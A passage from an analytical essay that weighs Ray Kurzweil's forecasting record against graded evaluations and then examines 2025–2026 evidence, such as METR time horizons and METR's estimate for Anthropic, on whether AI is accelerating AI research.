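The gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes mostly from interpretation. Armstrong told his volunteers to decide what a word such as "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. Timing does not explain the gap, because Armstrong also gave Kurzweil two extra years and asked whether each statement was true by 2011.

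Kurzweil's best reply would be that the volunteers did not know how far technology had advanced. One of Armstrong's readers suggested testing this by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction and seeing how many changed their minds. Doing so would be unlikely to close a gap of 44 percentage points.

How a grader divides the text into predictions also affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives a score of one out of two, even though the second was easy to predict. A grader who treated the passage as a single prediction would have marked it false.

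The volunteers made 531 assessments, only about three for each statement, so the 42 per cent is a rough figure. Armstrong's second exercise, in 2020, was more thorough, with 34 people making 3,078 assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, or about 29 per statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

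The graders agreed moderately well. On a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, the standard deviation of their answers averaged 0.97. It would be zero if everyone agreed, about 1.4 if the answers were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the graders chose 1 and half chose 5. They disagreed most about whether computers were so widespread that a student not having one was "rarely an issue". They agreed perfectly on five statements, all of which they judged false.

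These percentages mean little without a baseline. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was well above chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But nobody knows what accuracy chance would produce for such varied statements. A more useful baseline would be the share of the predictions that an ordinary reader would have accepted in 1999.

Luu also scored other forecasters for accuracy. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's 7 per cent is ordinary for the profession. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. A forecaster can therefore score well by choosing easy questions, and Kurzweil chose many hard ones.

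### Computing against everything else

Armstrong did not sort his results by field, but the individual predictions show a pattern. All the predictions in the table come from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

| Field | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Software | neural networks in wide use by 2019 | correct |
| Computer hardware | the speed of a human brain for about $4,000 by 2019 | hundreds of times too slow |
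| Virtual reality | fully convincing artificial touch by 2019 | not available |
| Nanotechnology | carbon nanotube circuits prevalent by 2019 | chips still made of silicon |
| Medicine | life expectancy over 100 by 2019 | about 79 in the United States |
| Economy | continued expansion up to 2009 | a deep recession |
| Society | privacy still a major political issue in 2019 | correct |

Kurzweil's predictions about software were the most accurate. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that several predictions about speech recognition and machine translation had come true only shortly before 2019, and doubted that anyone extrapolating from the methods of 1999 would have made them. The same reader thought Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology.

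The failure in hardware is awkward for Kurzweil because his method is supposed to predict hardware prices. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares the prediction with a desktop computer that cost more than $10,000 and finds the computer about a thousand times too slow. The comparison is a little unfair, since graphics cards would have given more speed for the money, but they would still have been a few hundred times too slow. If the trend in Kurzweil's 2024 book continues, the predicted speed will cost about $6,000, adjusted for inflation since 1999, in around 2030, which is 31 years after the forecast instead of 20.

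Kurzweil's record is worst in medicine. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu notes that he put the gain at the time at almost half a year annually, when it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the predicted date to 2029, 18 years later than his 2001 forecast. His 2024 book moves it only one more year, to 2030.

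Social predictions did well when they were that an existing problem would persist. Graders gave their highest accuracy rating for 2019 to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. Predictions of sweeping economic change did badly. A review in *Forbes* found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong, and *The New Atlantis*, commenting on that review, singled out the claim that falling prices would spread from computers to the rest of the economy and keep it expanding.

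Other forecasters have also done better on computing than on other subjects. Richard Albright had a panel grade 100 predictions for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Open Philanthropy considers this way of grading them reasonable. The panel judged about 80 per cent of the predictions about computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in each of the other fields. Kurzweil's relative success with computing may therefore be due as much to the subject as to his skill.

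### The wager on 2029

None of these scores covers Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI, because its date has not arrived. In 2002 he bet on it against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. They staked $20,000 through the Long Now Foundation, and the winner chooses the charity that gets the money. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a Turing test by the end of 2029.

The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*, are demanding. In each trial, three judges interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by exchanging text messages. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

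1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A test session has at least three trials, though the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. Even a perfect imitation could fail a trial by chance. If each judge guessed at random which of the four candidates was the machine, two or more would pick the computer about 16 per cent of the time.

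The experiments of 2025 were much shorter. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk to a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a particular persona, and 36 per cent of the time without that instruction. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so judges found the version with a persona more convincing than the real people. They also chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of them were not hard to fool.

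Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got nearly the opposite result. With no time limit, only one participant mistook the machine for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, so Temtsin suggests that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. That is plausible, but the experiment used an older model, GPT-4, which may account for part of the difference.

*Beyond pass or fail* (October 2026) described a larger comparison, in which 1,904 people judged answers written by humans and GPT-4, and another 1,920 judged answers written by humans and GPT-5. The two models also acted as judges. Each person made a single judgment, so the task was again much narrower than the wager's interviews.

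A longer conversation is harder for a machine because it has to avoid mistakes throughout. Suppose a machine gives itself away in only 5 per cent of five-minute conversations, and the risk stays constant. Over two hours it would give itself away 71 per cent of the time, and its chance of fooling at least two of three judges would be about one in five. A judge with two hours can also try tests that don't fit into five minutes, such as teaching the candidate an invented game and returning to it an hour later.

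In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, did not regard his bet as settled, and expected a long period of dubious claims. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have put his chance of winning at 85 per cent (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

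In his 2010 review, Kurzweil also prepares a defence in case he loses his bet with Kapor. If a machine fails the Turing test in 2029 but passes in 2033, he says, Kapor would win the money but his own vision would be "essentially correct". He has a point, because four years would be a small error in a forecast made more than thirty years ahead. But it would still be a miss, and the clearest way to report it would be to say that he was four years out.

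### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A single forecaster may be lucky or unlucky, so it helps to look at many. Armstrong and Sotala used a dataset from the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in California, whose assistants had searched the literature and found 257 statements about the future of AI. Many gave no date, and some were conditional plans, such as the claim that scanning a brain and simulating it would produce an AI. Armstrong and Sotala kept the 95 that gave a time for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year.

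More than a third of the predictions gave dates 15 to 25 years ahead, and the same cluster appeared among old predictions that had already failed. A date twenty years away may therefore reflect a habit of forecasters rather than knowledge about AI. About twenty years is near enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecaster will not soon be embarrassed.

The study also wrongly reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, which many people took to mean that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the date. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to mistakes in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The correction removes one reason for thinking that experts predict no better than anyone else, but it does not show that they predict well.

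The sample of predictions is biased in a way that no correction can fix. People who publish a date are more likely to think AI is near than people who consider the question pointless, and people who think AI is near are also more likely to enter the field. The 95 predictions are therefore poor evidence of what researchers as a group believed, although they are good evidence of what published predictions look like. In a talk on the study, Armstrong concluded that forecasters should widen their error bars.

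Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that forecasters predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes. If the law were true, their predicted dates would cluster shortly before their expected years of death. Armstrong and Sotala compared the two dates for each forecaster and found no such cluster.

Kurzweil's dates fit the law only loosely. He was born in 1948, and in 1999 an American man of his age could expect to live until about 2026 or 2027. Human-level AI in 2029 would come slightly too late for him, and a singularity in 2045 much too late. His medical forecast for 2030 fits better, because longer lives would let him reach 2045. His record is also worst on this claim, which makes it a stronger candidate for wishful thinking than his forecast of machine intelligence.

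### The sceptics' record

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one of the few sceptics who have put dates on their predictions and checked the results. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050, and promised to review them every year until then. In *predictions scorecard 2020 january 01* (2020), he explains that he wanted to temper expectations he saw as irrationally exuberant. His predictions about driverless cars were much closer than those of the companies that had promised them for around 2020.

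Brooks's predictions deserve the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's. He states many of them as "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. This prediction can fail only if such a robot arrives early, and it would be just as correct if the robot arrived in 2300 as in 2048. Progress is usually slower than the boldest forecasts, so a scorecard full of such predictions will usually look good.

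His wording can also be ambiguous. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027, researchers would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). If large language models count, he was right about the timing. But they also use deep learning, so a strict grader would say the prediction is still open.

Other sceptics have said that AI would not do something that it soon did:

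- In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later.
- In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer the question the following year.
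- In January 2023 Caplan, whose bets had earned him Luu's perfect score, bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his economics exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them two months later.

This list is as selective as any list of failed optimists. But the sceptics were mostly wrong about particular tasks, whereas early optimists such as Simon and Good were wrong about general ability. A machine can master a task without the broader intelligence that people assumed the task required. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also be able to do many other things. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess.

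Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and this is probably his best forecast. Chess had a rating scale, computers had been climbing it steadily, and the champion's rating was known, so he could estimate the date by extending the trend. Human-level AI has no such agreed target. The Turing test was supposed to provide one, but the example of chess suggests that a machine may pass it and still lack abilities that people expected to come with it.

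### From a hit rate to a singularity

Most of Kurzweil's correct predictions would have come true whether or not a singularity was coming. One prediction he marked as correct, for example, was that portable computers would become lighter and thinner. If lighter laptops were 95 per cent likely on his theory and 90 per cent likely if technology simply kept improving, their arrival would raise a reader's confidence in the singularity from 20 per cent to only about 21 per cent. Ten independent successes like this would raise it to 30 per cent.

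A prediction on which the two views disagree can matter more than all ten. Suppose Kurzweil's theory gave a 60 per cent chance that a computer as fast as a brain would cost about $4,000 by 2019, and the ordinary view gave a 5 per cent chance. The failure of that prediction would lower the probability of Kurzweil's theory from 20 per cent to just under 10. These probabilities are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to count correct predictions without considering how surprising each one was.

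The successes are also not independent. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a forecaster could make a thousand predictions about computer speed, one for each consecutive minute, and almost all of them would come true or fail together. Kurzweil's predictions about laptops, supercomputers and small devices are less extreme, but many of them depend on the same falling price of computing. The 147 predictions may therefore provide a few dozen separate pieces of evidence, or fewer.

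Kurzweil's longer-range predictions were also less accurate. His score with Armstrong's volunteers fell from 42 per cent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 per cent for those twenty years ahead. This counts against his forecasts for 2029 and 2045, which he made thirty and forty years ahead.

Some readers of the 2020 assessment suspected that Kurzweil predicts the right events but too early. If he is always about ten years early, human-level AI would come in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the dates would be 2059 and 2085. No one has shown that his errors follow either rule, and extra time would not make a prediction such as nanotube circuits come true if engineers never need them.

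His record is most encouraging on software. In 1999 he correctly predicted that within twenty years machines would translate speech and neural networks would be widely used, when few people were confident of either. That is a reason to take his date for human-level AI more seriously than a guess, though not to give it a probability near 86 per cent. It is not a reason to trust his forecast that nanorobots and long lives will follow, because his earlier predictions in medicine and nanotechnology mostly failed.

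## Whether the evidence of 2025 and 2026 is new

When Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, he could measure the price of computing, but he had no general measure of how much human work a machine could do. Nobody could check whether AI was speeding up AI research either, because AI systems contributed almost nothing to it. Researchers have since attempted both measurements. The most important result came in November 2026 from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

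### Time horizons

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon get nearly every question right, so researchers write a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones. METR's time horizon, the measure Tadepalli used, addresses this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale.

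Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon. They timed experts on tasks that ranged from a few seconds of programming to research problems of eight hours or more. They then gave the tasks to AI systems and fitted a curve to each system's results, showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. It was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best systems of early 2025, and the best systems' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

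The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of METR's results:

| System | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best systems would have reached 12 hours in about May 2027. They reached that 15 months earlier, though METR changed its set of tasks in between. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that change, the horizon of recent models was doubling every three and a half months, which is tenfold growth a year instead of the 3.3-fold that a seven-month doubling would give. The post forecast that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

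The horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon only 27 minutes. If the risk of failure per minute had been constant, the 80 per cent horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The drop was probably larger because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty for a machine. *Second Thoughts* also warned in 2025 that the study was little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers, because METR's tasks were mainly self-contained software work.

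The measure stopped working once the systems became too capable for the tasks. METR can locate the 50 per cent point only if a system fails enough long tasks, and it had few of them. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was already more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. For Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the spring of 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers higher readings unreliable with its present tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. To time three experts on each of twenty month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for about five years of expert work. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of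 fast progress up to early 2026, but they can't show whether progress has accelerated since.

### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. Its statistical model gives each AI system a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a. It predicts that the system will get a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) of the test right, so a system whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because many systems take several of the same tests, Epoch AI can place them on one scale and continue the series when an old test becomes too easy.

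On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The frontier rose by about 10 points a year over the first period and about 16 over the second. Most of the speed-up came in 2024, and the pace has been fairly steady since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted straight and bending curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. One good idea from human researchers can cause such an acceleration, so it is not evidence that AI is improving AI.

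Walsh's point that the shape of growth depends on the choice of scale also applies to this index. "Twice as fast" here means twice as many points a year, which may not be twice as much of anything an employer or a scientist would care about.

### What the companies report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

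The increase is striking, but the date of full automation it implies depends on which curve is fitted to the data. If the share of research led by Claude kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028. An S-curve through the same two data points would reach about 92 per cent by February 2027. Two points are too few to determine which curve is right, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

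OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives the supporting figures. For every eight hours of human labour, OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents. The median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, though OpenAI noted that its researchers also had more compute. Agents rarely did high-level planning, and more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help.

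In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a model it was releasing to the public. The related model GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in 2025, "High" means roughly that the model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineering assistant would. The next level, "Critical", is reserved for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI has thus officially acknowledged that AI is a strong assistant in AI research, which is well short of claiming that AI can do the research alone.

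Staff opinions are weaker evidence than these figures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that people judge such effects poorly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. Counting code avoids relying on opinion but requires assumptions about the code's quality. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumed that the new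 lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence because outsiders with access to internal data made the judgment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

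METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have found a true ratio of 1.3 or 3 surprising. In the main calculation, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and compared the slope of the scores since October 2025 with the slope before. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

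The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Under other reasonable choices of data and method, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

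Much of the result also depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's report on its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. A few models can shift such a trend considerably. In the spring, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the earlier line, or five months ahead of schedule, but its next release, Claude Opus 4.7, fell almost exactly on the line. Todd reasonably wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, though by November there were more models above the line.

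METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of it, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates from METR's two figures that AI alone makes the pace 1.7 times the historical one. The pace is about 1.7 if AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. The same share gives a pace between 1.2 and 2.6 when applied to METR's wider range.

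A 1.7-fold pace implies a much larger increase in research labour. Suppose, as in earlier estimates, that software supplies half of AI progress and labour supplies a third of the input to software research. Software would then have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would take about fourteen times as much labour. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own gain at twelvefold. This is only weak support for the 1.7 figure, because staff had reported half that gain a few months earlier, which by the same arithmetic would raise the overall pace to just 1.4 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

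In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the estimated acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade. Progress could be slower on the messier work that may matter most, such as choosing a research direction. The earlier period could also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is.

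Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another of Mowshowitz's posts. Anthropic could redact anything not public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its main conclusions freely. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

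Anthropic's earlier public statements understated its progress, although a company about to sell shares might want to look as if it is progressing quickly. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The estimate of about two is therefore credible, but it deserves less confidence than a published measurement that other researchers could repeat.

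### Evidence that the loop does not yet sustain itself

Research can speed up without an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. They call such acceleration self-sustaining. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, but the paper was published on 15 September, seven weeks before METR's estimate.

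Their basic model has two feedback effects. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps to find it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Let e₁ be the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of new discoveries, e₂ the effect of AI capability on that rate, and e₃ the effect of better algorithms on capability. Acceleration sustains itself if

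e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1.

Suppose e₁ is zero, e₂ is 1.2 and e₃ is 0.5. The sum is 0.6, so percentage growth slows as the algorithms improve. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, e₂ would be 2.4 and the sum would be 1.2, so growth would accelerate. When AI does all the research, the condition reduces to the familiar requirement that r be above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in points on the Epoch index so that it can be compared with data. It is met if each extra point of capability raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of their own gains, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At 15 points a year, the threshold amounts to an eightfold annual rise in productivity, and the estimate to a rise of about 3.6-fold. If engineers exaggerate their gains, the true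 figure is lower. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

METR's result doesn't contradict theirs. Anthropic could double its pace while its use of compute and AI agents keeps growing, and the acceleration could still fade if that growth stopped. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause, which leaves open how much the continuing growth contributed. It saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

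Other contrary evidence also predates METR's estimate. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had shown little progress on real research tasks, even as their scores on other tests rose. If he is right, AI may be doing more of the routine work without getting much better at the work that limits research. His argument is about OpenAI models that were public by September, so METR's findings on Anthropic's unreleased models do not refute it.

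Also in September, MIT Sloan described a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads had not risen correspondingly, so it is unclear whether users gained anything. An AI laboratory may turn code into progress more efficiently, since researchers can run an experiment without finding customers for it. The study is still a good reason to distrust any measure of progress that counts lines of code.

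METR's own experiments give the most cautious figures. In early 2025 it randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and the programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI. In a later study, which METR (2026) reported in February, the same programmers took about 18 per cent less time with AI and a new group about 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was larger, because programmers who relied most on AI avoided the study rather than work without it. These experiments involved older systems and open-source software, so they do little to rule out larger gains for Anthropic's staff using better models a year later.

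### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over coding and then research at a leading company during 2027. People often combine different forecasters' predictions about different events into one account, in which the group later moved its forecast to the early 2030s, then to 2028 and finally back to 2027.

One of the group's milestones is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which such a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The dates below are medians, so each forecaster considers earlier and later arrival equally likely. They come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*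 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), except Lifland's earlier date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes from a statement that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
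| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before METR's report | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In this series, only Lifland's median was ever in the 2030s. In April the group moved their forecasts earlier because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. In August they added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding, which assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the doubling time at five months, the present speed-up at 2 and the speed-up required for an Automated Coder at 20. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. A present speed-up of only 1.2, the upper figure he took from METR's experiment, would make the date a year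 later, and one of 4, as Anthropic's staff claimed, would make it September 2027.

METR's report then brought the forecast dates forward sharply. Before it appeared, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The group calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August it had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. Several new calculations gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasts assume that companies and governments do not deliberately slow down.

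Most of these calculations start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Nor do other forecasters who moved their dates after reading the same report independently confirm the result. Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, which seems closer to what a single, heavily redacted report can support.

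Larger groups of forecasters have given much later dates, usually for more demanding events and always before METR's report. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Together these answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute's superforecasters, who have unusually good records on earlier questions, gave a median of 2047 under the same condition. But the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

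In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap shows that the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded.

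Forecasters on Metaculus gave earlier dates. In July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. The second milestone requires a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test and direct a robot to assemble a model car, so it depends partly on robotics. Evidence from software research is a weak guide to progress in that field.

### What is new since 2005

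Direct measurements of what AI can do are new, and so is an outside estimate that AI is accelerating AI research. They make human-level AI around 2029 more plausible, at least for intellectual work done on a computer, than it was when the case rested on hardware prices and brain scans. They support Good's argument more directly than Kurzweil's because they concern the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI.

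The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not yet show that the loop will run away. Even if r is below 1, progress should speed up while AI takes over more of the research, because the effective workforce is growing. The difference between r above 1 and r below 1 should appear once AI does all the research. If compute then stays fixed and software progress starts at twice the historical rate, a further tenfold improvement in software would raise the pace to almost five times the historical rate under the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use. If λ were instead 0.2 smaller than β, the pace would fall to about 1.3 times the historical rate. At a doubled pace, a tenfold improvement might take about a year, so measurements like METR's could distinguish the two possibilities fairly soon after full automation, if companies allow them.

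There is no comparable new evidence that people will merge with machines by 2045. METR's tasks and Epoch AI's tests do not involve nanorobots, connections to the neocortex or human lifespan. Faster AI research could eventually help with all of these, but Kurzweil was already relying on that expectation in 2005.

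## How to weigh long trends against near-term difficulty

Kurzweil forecasts from long trends, while Allen and Greaves reasoned from problems that were still unsolved. Researchers have tested both approaches on technologies whose later history is known, though mostly over shorter periods than the forty years between Kurzweil's 2005 book and 2045. Trends have done better at predicting what a working technology will cost. There is much less evidence on which approach better predicts whether a technology that does not yet exist will work.

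### How quickly the error of a trend forecast grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. They then used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past years and comparing them with what happened. For each starting year, they took the average change over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years forward, producing 6,391 forecasts in all.

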